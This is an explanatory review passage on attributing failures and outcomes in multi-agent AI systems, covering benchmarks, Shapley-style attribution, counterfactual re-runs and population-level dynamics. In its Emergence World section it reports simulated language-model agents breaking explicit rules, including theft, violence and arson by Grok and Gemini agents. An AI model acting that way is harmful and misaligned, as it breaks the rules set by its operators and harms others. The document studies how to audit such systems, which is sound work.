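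The three experts behind Who&When spent about 84 hours identifying by hand the agent and step that caused each failure in its 184 runs, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. Language models did much worse in 2025. The best method for naming the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best for naming the step was right in only 14.2%.

Results have improved since then. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, use a language model to turn the log into a graph showing which earlier steps each step took information from. They trace the graph backwards from the wrong answer to find where an error entered and was never corrected. They also look for loops, in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. This leaves at most four candidate steps, and the model judges whether fixing each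 one would have made the run succeed. The table shows their accuracy on the two parts of Who&When, one with runs of a hand-built five-agent system and the other with runs of teams assembled by an algorithm.

| Method | Hand-built: agent | Hand-built: step | Algorithm-built: agent | Algorithm-built: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Showing a model the whole log at once | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
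| Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

The agent columns look better partly because naming the right agent is easier than naming the right step. As *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, an agent usually speaks several times in a run, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. There are also few agents to choose from. In the 121 algorithm-built cases that *POIROT* (2026) used, 23 teams had two agents, 89 had three and nine had four.

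Newer language models alone haven't solved the problem. Liao and colleagues got their best results with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and three more recent models found the right step less often with the same method. *ReCast* (2026) reports that three recent models scored between about 11% and 32% on Who&When and a similar benchmark when asked to check logs step by step. Liao and colleagues had also tried one of these three. Guo and colleagues tested a method that checks how each agent used what it received. On 1,228 failed runs, it found the right step 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often than a model shown the whole log did.

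A perfect score may not be possible, because people disagree about the right answer. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators working independently all marked the same point of failure in 74% of cases. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) criticizes existing benchmarks for treating the task as rigid labelling when the answer is often ambiguous. Whether an error is decisive also depends on what would have happened if it had been corrected. Neither the experts nor Liao and colleagues' model reran the task to find out, so the benchmark measures agreement with expert opinion about causes.

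MAST, a failure taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues, only requires identifying the kind of failure. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes 14 kinds in three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of results. MAST comes with more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven agent frameworks. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) cites its validation, in which a language model matched expert labels with 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. So models are fairly good at recognizing the kind of failure. MAST doesn't label the step where a failure occurred, so researchers can't use it to test whether models can find that step.

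### Why one guilty step is a team idea

Some of this work would scale to larger groups. The number of checks needed to cover every pair of steps in a log grows with the square of the log's length, but Guo and colleagues check at most two likely sources for each step. For the longest hand-built logs, which have 130 steps, that means fewer than 260 checks instead of 8,385. The selective version did at least as well as the exhaustive one on three of the four sets where they compared the two. However, the model reads the complete log for every check. With 1,200 agents taking 1,000 actions each, the log would have 1.2 million entries, far too many for a model to read at once.

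The definition of a decisive error causes more trouble than the length. Who&When assumes that exactly one agent acts at each step, so there is always an earliest error. In a population, hundreds of agents may act at once. There may also be no decisive error. Suppose two agents independently give a colleague the same wrong figure, and either figure alone would mislead it. Liao and colleagues define a correction as changing one step and letting the rest of the run unfold. Correcting either agent alone then doesn't help, because the other still gives the wrong figure, so by this definition neither is to blame. This will happen more often as more agents do similar things.

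*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for each failure because several causes can interact. That is more realistic, but a list of causes doesn't show how much each one contributed. Shares do show this, which is a reason to return to them when explaining outcomes in large populations.

### A formula instead of re-runs

*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026), a preprint by researchers in Shanghai, adapts a version of the Shapley value that Robert Aumann and Shapley developed in 1974 for games with a continuum of players. Each agent has a few recorded features $z_i$, such as how often it posted, and a formula $f$ turns everyone's features into one macro indicator. The method starts from a baseline $z^0$, usually zero activity, and fades in all agents together until they reach their recorded values. At every point on the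 way, it measures how much the indicator would rise if agent $i$'s features alone increased slightly. The sum of these effects is the agent's attribution:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{d} (z_{i,d} - z^0_d) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_{i,d}}\bigl(z^0 + \tau (z - z^0)\bigr)\, d\tau$$

Here $d$ indexes the features, and $\tau$ runs from 0 (nobody active) to 1 (everyone as recorded). This is a path integral, which adds up effects along the path between those two states. The shares again satisfy efficiency, symmetry, dummy and linearity. They equal ordinary Shapley values if the indicator is a plain sum or average over agents, but not in general.

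No coalitions appear in this formula, so nobody has to run the system without some of its agents. In the researchers' main example, the calculation becomes very simple. They describe each social-media account by its followers, its posts on a topic and the replies to those posts, and take the logarithm of each count plus one. They call the results $a$, $b$ and $c$. The indicator, which they call heat, multiplies the averages of the three features and takes another logarithm:

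$$f = \log(1 + \bar a\,\bar b\,\bar c)$$

Working out the integral gives each account this share of the heat:

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{a_i}{\sum_j a_j} + \frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j} + \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}\right)$$

An account's share is the average of its shares of the three features. This calculation is so simple that it took only about 9 milliseconds for a million accounts. Sampled Shapley values with 1,000 samples took about 15 minutes on the same machine.

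If no such shortcut exists, the computer has to approximate the integral. The researchers tried this with an indicator computed by a small neural network. Their default settings left a 39% gap between the sum of the shares and the change they should add up to. Finer steps cut the gap to 0.3%, and the calculation still took only 16.7 seconds for 1.67 million accounts. Users can easily check this gap to judge whether they can trust the result.

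The method is fast, but it doesn't estimate how the other agents would have behaved if one agent had been absent. If an account starts a rumour and a thousand others repeat it, the repeated posts count towards the shares of the accounts that repeated it. The feature for replies captures some of the first account's influence, but only when other accounts reply to it directly. When the researchers write that an agent "drove" a phenomenon, they mean that it has a large share of the attribution, and they expressly don't claim counterfactual causation. The method therefore only divides up a formula, and its results can only be as meaningful as that formula.

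### A million accounts and a panel of 100

The researchers applied the method to 1,671,587 active accounts on the social network Bluesky, using 14 days of public data from April 2026. They chose five topics: Mythos (a technology topic), tariffs, a golf tournament, Earth Day and a wrestling event. They wanted to know whether studying 100 accounts would lead to the same conclusions as studying all of them.

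They drew their main panel, the subset that a study examines, from the 5% of accounts with the highest combined score for followers and activity on the topic. They consider this a plausible approximation of how small studies pick their subjects. For Mythos, the top 10% of accounts by followers carried 24% of the heat in the full population, but accounts from the same top 10% carried 48% in the panel of 100. Someone who read only the small study would conclude that prominent accounts were twice as important as they were.

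Heat is one of four indicators in the study. The linear indicator adds up each account's three features and averages that sum across accounts. The other two are the variance of the sum and its Gini difference, which is half the average gap between two accounts. Both measure how unequal the accounts are. The next table adds up the published shares of the top 10% for Mythos. For the variance and Gini indicators, these are net shares, because below-average accounts can have negative shares.

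| Indicator | Share of the top 10%, all accounts | Share of the top 10%, panel of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 17% | 96% |
| Heat | 24% | 48% |
| Gini difference | 43% | 99% |
| Variance | 52% | 99% |

With all accounts included, the share of the top 10% ranges from 17% to 52% depending on the indicator chosen, which is wider than the gap between 24% and 48%. Researchers therefore need to decide what to measure before they consider the size of the panel.

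The reach feature uses the logarithm of follower counts, which makes prominent accounts look less important than raw counts would. An account with a million followers gets $\log(1{,}000{,}001) \approx 13.8$ and one with 100 followers gets 4.6, so a ten-thousandfold difference in followers becomes a threefold difference in the feature. The feature also includes accounts that didn't take part in a topic. Only about 5,000 to 10,000 accounts were active on any one topic, and the remaining 99% account for nearly all of the feature's total. Since the feature decides a third of the heat, close to a third of the credit for each topic went to accounts that never posted about it. The finding that ordinary accounts received most of the attribution is correct for this formula, but it doesn't mean that they were all talking about Mythos.

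The choice of baseline can also affect the ranking of accounts. Baselines of zero and the population's average gave virtually the same ranking. Using the first day's activity instead left the top ten mostly the same, but the full ranking had a correlation of only about 0.1 with the original. This is a serious weakness for finding out who changed the conversation, because the first day is a natural baseline for that question.

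The method can also divide the indicator by day. In the full population, the wrestling topic peaked just after the event's first night, and the bottom 90% of accounts contributed 82% of that day's heat. The Earth Day topic peaked two days early, and prominent accounts played a larger part in it. According to the researchers, the biased panel would have shown the most prominent accounts contributing the most for every topic on every day.

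### Three agents valued 1, 2 and 6

If every share were too large by the same factor, the small study could correct them all afterwards by dividing by that factor. The preprint's central theorem shows that this correction always works for linear indicators but can fail for others. An example with three agents, whose recorded values are 1, 2 and 6, shows why.

When the group outcome is the mean, the three agents' values add up to 9, so their shares are $1/9$, $2/9$ and $6/9$. If a study misses the first agent, the other two values add up to 8, and the shares become $2/8$ and $6/8$, each $9/8$ times the old share. A single factor therefore corrects every share in the panel. This holds for any values and any panel, because each agent's part of the mean depends only on its own value.

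The variance is different because it depends on each agent's distance from the mean, and the mean depends on everybody. Start all three agents at zero and fade them in. At point $\tau$ their values are $\tau$, $2\tau$ and $6\tau$, and their mean is $3\tau$. The variance of three values changes at a rate of $\frac{2}{3}$ times an agent's distance from the mean when that agent's value rises. For the third agent this is $\frac{2}{3}(6\tau - 3\tau) = 2\tau$, which integrates to 1 between $\tau = 0$ and $\tau = 1$. Multiplying by its value gives an attribution of 6. In general, with $n$ agents whose mean is $m$, the result is

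$$\phi_i = \frac{z_i (z_i - m)}{n}$$

The first agent gets $1 \times (1-3)/3 = -2/3$ and the second gets $2 \times (2-3)/3 = -2/3$. The three attributions add up to the variance, $14/3$, and dividing each by it gives shares of $-1/7$, $-1/7$ and $9/7$.

Without the first agent, the mean and variance are both 4. The second agent gets $2 \times (2-4)/2 = -2$ and the third gets $6 \times (6-4)/2 = 6$, so their shares are $-1/2$ and $3/2$. No single factor converts the old shares to these, since the second agent's share is multiplied by $7/2$ and the third agent's by $7/6$.

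| | Agent valued 1 | Agent valued 2 | Agent valued 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the mean, all three | 1/9 | 2/9 | 6/9 |
| Share of the mean, without the first | – | 2/8 | 6/8 |
| Factor needed | – | 9/8 | 9/8 |
| Share of the variance, all three | −1/7 | −1/7 | 9/7 |
| Share of the variance, without the first | – | −1/2 | 3/2 |
| Factor needed | – | 7/2 | 7/6 |

In the example, leaving out the first agent lowers the variance from $14/3$ to 4, yet the agent's share of the variance is negative. People could easily misread that share as meaning that the agent's presence makes the group less varied. The share is negative because the baseline is zero. The formula compares an agent valued 1 with an agent valued 0, and 1 is closer to the others. Heuillet and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they had to decide what a missing agent should do.

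### How far the theorem reaches

The researchers conclude that for nonlinear indicators, analysing the full population is "a requirement rather than a methodological choice", but their results support a weaker claim.

The theorem gives examples of nonlinear indicators that fail, including the variance, but doesn't prove that all of them do. The researchers suspect that the failure is more general but have not proved it. They also measured the failure on the Bluesky data by choosing the best single factor for each panel and calculating how much of the panel's shares it left unexplained. In the hand example, the best factor is about 1.2 and leaves a residual of 0.21. All three nonlinear indicators failed in the panels of prominent accounts, but heat failed much less badly, with a residual between 0.10 and 0.30, compared with around 0.9 for the variance and 0.97 for the Gini difference.

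The theorem also rules out only a single factor, so a slightly better correction may work. In the example, someone who has seen only the agents valued 2 and 6 but knows that the population's mean is 3 can calculate $2 \times (2-3) = -2$ and $6 \times (6-3) = 18$. Their ratio is $-1$ to 9, as in the full population. For the variance, a small study needs one extra number, the population's mean, to get its members' relative shares right.

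The researchers attribute the size of the effect in the biased panel of 100 mainly to how they drew the panel. About 19 or 20 of its members belonged to the top 1%, compared with one in a typical random panel. Shares within a panel have to add up to 100%, so a panel full of prominent accounts will give them most of the credit whatever the formula. Nonlinearity isn't the main reason, since the share of the top 1% also rose from 2% to about 22% for the linear indicator, where the theorem guarantees a repair. Making the panel bigger doesn't help as long as it comes from the same pool. For heat, the top 1% had a share of about 11% in a biased panel of 100 and still had 10% in one of 100,000, compared with 3.7% in the full population.

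Random panels do much better once they are large. For the variance, the residual fell from 0.046 with 100 random accounts to 0.0016 with 100,000. For heat, a random panel of 100 gave the top 1% of accounts too small a share of the credit (0.8%), and panels of 1,000 and 10,000 gave unsteady results. A panel of 100,000, or 6% of the population, gave a share of 3.9%, which is close to the correct value. A researcher who can read only some of the transcripts should therefore choose a large random sample.

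It is also unclear how much of this applies to AI agents. The Bluesky accounts belong mostly to people, and the researchers tried to filter out the bots. Their tests with simulated agents were far smaller, with 10 households in a model economy, 20 users of a social network and 1,000 agents in a third simulation. In the third, language models supplied only some personas and messages at the start, and fixed rules determined everything else. The researchers reset the five agents with the largest attributions to an inactive baseline. In the economy, this cut the indicator by 76%, compared with 40% for five random agents, although five agents are half of that population. Among the 1,000 agents, it cut the indicator by 1.5%, compared with 0.2% for random agents. Leaving out one agent at a time and recalculating identified the important agents about equally well, so the additional axiom that the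 path integral satisfies brought no visible benefit in these tests.

### One coordinator among 10,000

Random sampling works for averages because most agents resemble many others, but an investigator often wants to find the exception. Suppose that one coordinator among 10,000 agents tells the others what to do. A random panel of 100 agents would miss it 99% of the time. If there were ten coordinators, the panel would still miss all of them about 90% of the time. To have a 95% chance of including a single coordinator, the panel would need 9,500 agents, nearly the whole population.

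Including every agent doesn't guarantee that the coordinator will stand out. Suppose the coordinator sends one message, and each of the other 9,999 agents then posts ten. If the macro indicator is the average number of posts per agent, the path integral credits each agent with its own posts. The coordinator gets 1 part in 99,991, or 0.001%, and ranks last, even though all four axioms hold.

Shapley values from re-runs would instead average each agent's contribution over random orders of adding the agents. If the others post nothing without the coordinator, adding it produces ten posts for every agent already present, which is half of them on average. The coordinator would therefore get about 50% of the total and each of the others about 0.005%, so an investigator would spot it immediately. But estimating these values with 1,000 samples per agent would take 20 million runs of a population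 of 10,000, and would require a simulator in which the other agents react to the coordinator's absence as they would in reality.

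## Re-running the system to test a cause

The most direct way to find out whether a coordinator made 9,999 other agents post is to run the population again without the coordinator. This counterfactual re-run is easy with five cars in a simulator but expensive with 1,200 language-model agents. It may be impossible if the agents keep learning, join and leave, or belong to other companies.

### Restoring the failed rescue

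In the failed rescue, the flying robot hovers over the victim and no driving robot arrives. An engineer suspects that the first driving robot made a mistake at step 12, when it waited instead of moving north. She restores the simulator to its state at step 12, replaces that one action, and lets all three policies choose freely from then on. Because the outcome depends partly on chance, she repeats this with 100 random seeds, the starting numbers for the simulator's chance events. She also runs 100 seeds from the same state with the original action. If the rescue succeeds in 80 of the changed runs and 30 of the unchanged ones, changing the action raised the success rate by 50 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6 points.

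The unchanged runs also test the simulator. If the rescue never failed in them, the saved state probably lacks something that mattered in the real mission. To test a whole robot instead of one action, the engineer removes it or makes it stand still. Like Heuillet and colleagues, the engineer has to decide what a missing agent should do.

Re-running the system shows what would have happened if one of the robots had acted differently at step 12, which a share of credit doesn't show. Anyone with the same simulator can check the result. The re-run doesn't show what in the robot's network led it to wait.

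Fresh seeds can also change which chance events occur. Suppose the radio link between the robots drops one message in ten, and it dropped one during the failed mission. The radio works in most of the new runs, so they show how often a rescue succeeds from step 12, but not whether this particular rescue would have succeeded. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by sampling only chance events that fit the recorded run. Different models of chance can fit the same record and still disagree about what would have happened otherwise, so the method needs a further assumption that can't be checked from the record. The paper assumes that one can order the possible values of each variable so that a higher random draw never produces a lower value.

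### A language model that queries a driving simulator

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to choose which changes to test. Its method, AXIS, lets the model query a simulator in four ways. WHATIF forces one agent to take a given action from a given time, REMOVE takes one agent out from the start, ADD puts a new one in, and WHAT looks up what an agent was doing at a given time.

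In one scenario, car 0 is driving in the right lane when car 1 cuts in from the left and brakes hard to leave the road. Car 0 moves to the left lane, and a user asks why. The language model receives a text description of what car 0 observed, with the cars' movements summarized as actions such as "change lane". It then sends a query, gets the simulated result, and drafts an explanation. It can repeat this for up to ten rounds before writing the final version. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1, tested what happened when car 1 didn't cut in, and then when car 1 wasn't there. Car 0 had no need to avoid anything in either case, so its explanation gave car 1's manoeuvre as the cause.

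Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten driving scenarios with two to five vehicles. In five, everyone drives sensibly; in two, another car behaves irrationally; and in three, something blocks the view. Users asked 22 questions in total about these scenarios. Five language models, all from 2024 or 2025, wrote explanations with and without the simulator. A sixth model, Claude 3.5, was the only evaluator. It rated each explanation's correctness from 1 to 5 by comparing it with one written by the researchers. It also used the explanations to pick the car's goal and next action from four options. The table converts the published accuracies into numbers of questions, with each cell showing the result without AXIS, then with it.

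| Model writing the explanation | Correctness (1–5) | Goals predicted, of 22 | Next actions predicted, of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 13 → 16 | 13 → 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 11 → 16 | 13 → 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 10 → 14 | 6 → 14 |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 12 → 15 | 13 → 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 11 → 11 | 13 → 11 |

Correctness rose for all five models and goal prediction improved for four, but next-action prediction got worse for three. Across all the models, Claude predicted 65% of goals with AXIS, 52% with explanations written from the record alone, without the simulator, and 56% with no explanation. So explanations helped with this task only when they were written with access to the simulator. Claude predicted 57% of next actions with AXIS and 53% with no explanation, a difference too small to mean much with so few questions.

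The correctness scores are probably too high. The language model writes a draft after each round, and Gyevnár and colleagues report the draft that Claude rated best, while the comparison method got only one attempt. A real user wouldn't know which draft to choose. They also chose what to include in the prompts by measuring correctness on three of the ten test scenarios. Claude may also judge explanations differently from people. It rated the AXIS explanations less satisfying for three of the five models, often because they left out exact times and distances, which a human reader might not miss. The researchers plan a study with human participants.

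Some of the failures came from the language model, not the simulator. Models with up to seven billion parameters copied text from the prompt instead of forming a query. Around the seventh round, Llama tended to remove a car it hadn't tested before, and then based its whole explanation on that latest result. DeepSeek-V3 used WHATIF and REMOVE less and had the lowest correctness.

Gyevnár and colleagues say it is unclear how AXIS would scale to many more agents. With five cars, a model can remove each of the other four in turn and still have six rounds left, so the tests show little about how well it would choose which of 1,199 agents to remove. The published algorithm also runs only one simulation per query, and REMOVE takes out only one agent.

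### Learning which agents matter

In *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) define an agent as important if the team's reward changes a lot when that agent acts at random. Measuring this by brute force would take many re-runs for every agent at every step, which they consider highly inefficient, so they train a second set of agents to find the important agents in the team.

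Each member of the trained team gets a masking agent, which at every step either lets the member's action through or replaces it with a random one. The team's own policies stay frozen throughout. Training rewards the masking agents for replacing as many actions as possible while keeping the team's total reward close to its usual level, which the researchers estimate from 500 ordinary games. After training, a low probability of replacement at a given step means that the team member matters at that step.

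In a StarCraft battle with 27 trained units against 30 enemies, the method picked out the units on the flanks. They were spreading out to half-encircle the enemy, which an observer who watches only which units shoot could easily miss. In seven game tasks, randomizing the method's top-ranked agent changed the reward 11% to 118% more than randomizing the top-ranked agents of three older methods. In the 27-unit battle, the older methods did about as well as picking a unit at random. The result from that battle is one of the few for a group larger than the 19 warehouse robots of Boggess and colleagues.

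The test favours the method because it measures what the masking agents learned to predict. In a more independent check, Chen and colleagues added noise to what the top-ranked unit observed in the 27-unit battle. The reward fell by 1.41 when the new method picked the unit, compared with 0.35 to 0.48 when the older methods did. Of 36 people who watched marked replays, 75% found the new method's choices closest to their intuition, and 58% found them helpful for spotting flaws in a strategy.

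The search takes less computation than brute force but still requires a full training run, with a simulator and a numerical reward. If the team's policies change, the masking agents have to be retrained. Because the scores are learned over many games, they describe what usually matters in similar situations, and an investigator would still have to re-run a particular incident to find out what caused it.

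### Effects that pass through other agents

Changing one agent's action often affects the outcome indirectly, by making other agents act differently. Triantafyllou and colleagues separate this indirect effect from the direct one. In their example, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a simulated patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. At step 10, the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation. If the clinician had overridden it and given drugs that raise blood pressure, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success.

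Another simulation measures how much of this comes from the agents' reactions. It keeps the original treatment at step 10 but makes the clinician and the AI take all the later actions they would have taken after the override. The treatment now has about a 37% chance of succeeding. This probability is the agent-specific effect, and it makes up 45.6% of the total effect. The other 54.4% passes through the patient's condition.

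Triantafyllou and colleagues then use Shapley values to divide the agents' part between the AI and the clinician, and suggest using this division to assign blame. A clinician who has never worked with this version of the AI can't be expected to foresee its responses, so would bear 73.5% of the blame for the decision instead of all of it.

Their second experiment shows a problem with applying the method to populations. A language model plans for two actors that deliver objects on a grid. When the researchers force one actor to pick up the wrong object, the planner sends it to a different destination. The planner's share of the effect is still zero, because the method sets each actor's later movements directly, whether or not the planner sent the instruction. An agent that influences the world only by telling others what to do, such as the coordinator among 10,000 agents, will always look unimportant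 by this measure. Re-running the system without the coordinator would show its influence.

### Two agents that hide each other

Removing one agent at a time can also miss a cause completely. Suppose agents A and B both monitor a server, and a false alarm makes each of them send a shutdown command at noon. Either command is enough to shut down the server, so removing only A or only B doesn't change the outcome, and neither appears to be a cause.

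| Agents present | Does the server go down? | Change from the original run |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Yes | – |
| Only B | Yes | None |
| Only A | Yes | None |
| Neither | No | Outage avoided |

Only removing both agents shows the cause. Shapley values capture it because they include the case in which an agent joins an empty group, and they give A and B half the credit each. The masking agents of Chen and colleagues can also detect it, since they can randomize either A or B without changing the outcome, but not both. However, they may treat one of the two as important and the other as unimportant.

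A slightly different case is easier to solve. Suppose B sends its command at five past twelve, and only if the server is still running. In the real run, A acted and B did nothing. If the researcher removes A, the server still goes down, because B sends its command. But if the researcher removes A and also holds B to what it did in the real run, which was nothing, the server stays up. This doesn't work when the two commands are simultaneous, because B's recorded action is enough to cause the outage.

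Such interactions are common even in groups of two. Triantafyllou and colleagues examined 8,728 alternative actions that would probably have saved a simulated patient. They calculated how much of each effect passed through the clinician's reactions alone and through the AI's alone. The sum of these two amounts differed from the joint effect by up to 95%. Redundancy can produce such a gap, and so can an effect that needs both agents to react.

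### The price of testing everyone

Testing each of $N$ agents individually takes $N$ re-runs per seed, and testing every pair takes $N(N-1)/2$ more. With 100 seeds, nine agents require 900 runs for individuals and 3,600 for pairs, while 1,200 agents require 120,000 and about 72 million.

Each run also gets more expensive as the population grows, because more agents act in it. If 1,200 language-model agents take 1,000 actions each, one run needs 1.2 million model calls. Testing every individual would then take about 144 billion calls, which would cost 144 million dollars at a tenth of a cent per call. Testing every pair would cost about 86 billion dollars. The cost of testing individuals grows with the square of the population, and the cost of testing pairs grows with its cube. Even in the small delivery experiment, which had one language model and two simpler actors, Triantafyllou and colleagues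 found that the language model took up more than 90% of the time for each re-run.

Removing pairs of agents may not be enough either. If any one of ten agents would have shut the server down on its own, the outcome changes only if all ten are removed, and 1,200 agents form about $10^{24}$ groups of ten. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, testing 1,200 agents that had no effect would also produce about 60 false alarms.

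Searching can take far fewer runs if one agent alone caused the outcome. The researcher removes half of the population. If the outcome disappears, the agent responsible was in that half, and otherwise it was in the other. Eleven rounds of halving are enough to find one agent among 1,200. But removing 600 agents also changes much else in the system, so the outcome may disappear for unrelated reasons. Re-runs are therefore much better for testing a suspected agent than for finding one. 200 runs may be enough for that test, however many other agents there are.

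### Worlds that drift

Re-running the system requires a simulator, unchanged policies, a known list of members, and permission to run every agent's model again. Some methods replace the simulator with a learned model that predicts what would happen next. *MAGIC* (2026), for example, swaps one agent's action for several alternatives and compares the futures that the learned model predicts for its teammates, though it does this to train agents, not to explain them. An explanation made this way can only be as faithful as the model's predictions.

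*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town that comes close to ideal conditions. The researchers own the simulator and log every action, and each world starts with just ten language-model agents. The agents write diaries, label one another as friends or rivals, look things up on the internet and vote on laws. In each of four worlds, all ten agents ran on a single model, with a different model for each world. The agents in a fifth world ran on a mixture of the four. All five worlds ran for 15 days from the same starting conditions and rules.

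All ten agents in the Claude Sonnet 4.6 world survived without committing a crime, while the ten in the Grok 4.1 Fast world were gone within four days after a wave of violence and arson. Akkil and colleagues found that small differences in tool use and communication on the first day grew into qualitatively different behaviour by the second week. When they ran each configuration several times, the general outcome stayed the same but the numbers varied. Re-running the system can therefore show fairly reliably what happens to a world of Grok agents. It would be much harder to show how one remark on the first day affected the number of thefts on the fifteenth, because such numbers vary even when nobody changes anything.

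Each agent's behaviour also depends on the agents around it. Grok agents broke explicit rules in 4.6% of their actions when they were only with other Grok agents, and in 0.4% in the mixed world. For Claude agents, the rate rose from zero to 0.04%. These figures come from one representative run per world, and the Grok world collapsed early, so other factors may explain some of the difference. Still, an explanation such as "this agent doesn't steal" may stop being true when the agent's neighbours change, and removing an agent to test its influence changes the neighbours of all the others.

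Restoring the town to day 10 requires every diary, memory and relationship as it stood that day, and any tools the agents had written. It also requires the same weather and news, which the operators can switch off in advance but whose effects they can't undo afterwards. The town runs in real time, on New York time, so removing each of the ten agents in 100 runs each would take 41 years if done one run after another. The models would have been withdrawn long before then. Akkil and colleagues warn that exact reproduction depends on whether the vendors still offer the same versions, and propose using the closest successor, which may behave differently.

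Outside a laboratory, there may be no one with access to all the models. If the agents come from several companies, each company can at best re-run its own. Access can be limited even when the agents all come from one company. The outside investigators who studied about 1,200 OpenAI agents could not query the main model.

### Agents that leave and return

*Emergence World* starts with a known set of agents. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead tests what happens when agents keep dropping out. In its system, ScaleMAS, up to 128 language-model agents work on a task without communicating directly. They publish short messages in a shared store, search it, and cite the earlier messages they build on. A search returns only a few messages, and the system ranks frequently cited ones higher. Nobody can edit or delete a message,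 and readers don't see who wrote it.

In one experiment, a group of eight agents solved 49% of a set of mathematical proof problems when every agent was always present, and 22% when each agent had an 80% chance of missing each step. A single agent with the same chance of missing each step solved 2%. In another experiment, seven working agents found 19.4% of the contradictions hidden in a collection of software manuals, and adding an eighth agent that always failed did not change the score.

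Qi and colleagues measured how well the groups worked but did not try to explain them. Removing agents is unlikely to explain much about a group that copes well without them. On the contradiction task, 16 agents scored 29.4% and 128 agents scored 50.9%, so each additional agent raised the score by about 0.2 percentage points on average. Distinguishing such a small effect from chance takes roughly 500,000 yes-or-no results with the agent and as many without it. An agent may have mattered much more in a particular run, but re-runs with fresh seeds would average this away.

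Turnover also makes it unclear what removing an agent means. If an agent published an important message on the first day and left on the second, removing the agent on the third changes nothing, because the message is still there. The researcher could delete the message too, but would then have to either decide what to do about later messages that cite it or run everything again from the first day. The researcher also has to choose how to handle the other agents' absences. Replaying them as they happened ignores that the change might have kept an agent from leaving, while drawing them at random adds noise.

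The citations offer a partial way around this. The researchers traced correct answers back through the messages they cited. With eight agents, 24% of correct answers traced back to another agent's message naming a key document that the answering agent had never opened, up from 9% with two. Anyone can trace citations this way without re-running the system, even after the agents that wrote the messages have left. But the citations only show what an agent said it relied on, and it might have reached the same answer without the cited message.

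Every run in these experiments used the same agents. An open population also gains new agents, whose policies nobody has seen and whose arrival can make an explanation out of date, just as learning can.

### Making the experiment smaller

To reduce the computation, a researcher can re-run only the suspect's neighbourhood, meaning the suspect and the agents it dealt with, and play back the recorded messages of all the others. This should work well for a short incident with few contacts. But agents outside the neighbourhood cannot react to the change, so they will repeat their old messages even when these no longer make sense. It is also hard to decide where the neighbourhood should end. If each agent deals with ten others, there are up to 100 agents within two steps of the suspect and up to 910 within three, which is most of a population of 1,200. In a system such as ScaleMAS, where any agent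 can read any message, there may be no separate neighbourhood to re-run.

Another way is to change types of agent instead of individuals, for example by replacing every agent that runs on one model. With five types, there are five single tests and ten pairs, whatever the size of the population. This also solves the problem of redundant agents if they belong to the same type. However, such a test can miss large differences between agents of the same type. In the mixed world in *Emergence World*, two of the three agents that ran on Gemini 3 Flash committed 216 of the 237 recorded violations, and the third committed three. A test of the type would point to Gemini without distinguishing the two main offenders from the third agent. The single-model worlds also do not show what removing the Gemini agents from the mixed world would have done, because the other agents would have behaved differently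 without them.

The last option, a field experiment on part of the live population, needs neither a simulator nor access to the models. An operator could, for example, limit how many messages a randomly chosen half of the agents may send, then compare the two halves. This works even if the agents are learning and their policies are secret, as long as the operator can control the limit. But as Ferrarotti and colleagues warn, agents affect one another, so the unrestricted half also receives fewer messages and is no longer a fair comparison. Randomizing whole groups that have little contact with one another reduces this problem but leaves a smaller sample. With 1,200 agents in groups of 50, the operator compares 12 groups with 12 others. A field experiment also can't replay a past incident, so the operator would have to let the harmful behaviour occur again in some of the groups to find out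 what prevents it.

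## Group outcomes that no agent intends, and models of the whole group

Removing agents and dividing credit among them are both ways to find the agents that made a difference. Some populations have no such agents, because every agent follows the same harmless rule and the outcome comes from how their choices combine. Correct explanations of every agent may then fail to explain why the group did what it did.

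### A majority that grows by itself

Suppose that a large population chooses between options A and B, and that 55% of the agents start with A. In each round, every agent asks three others, picked at random, which option they hold, and adopts the majority view. If a share $x$ of the population holds A, all three hold A with probability $x^3$, and exactly two of them do with probability $3x^2(1-x)$. The share that holds A in the next round is therefore

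$$x' = x^3 + 3x^2(1-x) = 3x^2 - 2x^3$$

Starting from 55%, the share rises to 57%, 61%, 66%, 74%, 83% and, after six rounds, 92%. Two rounds later it is 99.9%.

None of the agents has agreement as a goal or has information about how many others hold A. A particular agent holds A because at least two of the three agents it asked did. This explanation is faithful, short, and complete for that agent, but a thousand explanations like it would not explain why a narrow majority became nearly unanimous.

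If each agent asked one other agent instead of three and copied its answer, the expected share of A would stay at 55% in every round, and a large group would stay divided for a long time. Yet the explanations of individual agents would hardly change. The outcome differs because of how the answers add up across the population, which also depends on who asks whom. Anyone who knows the rule and how the agents meet can calculate the outcome, but that calculation is about the group and isn't part of an explanation of any single agent.

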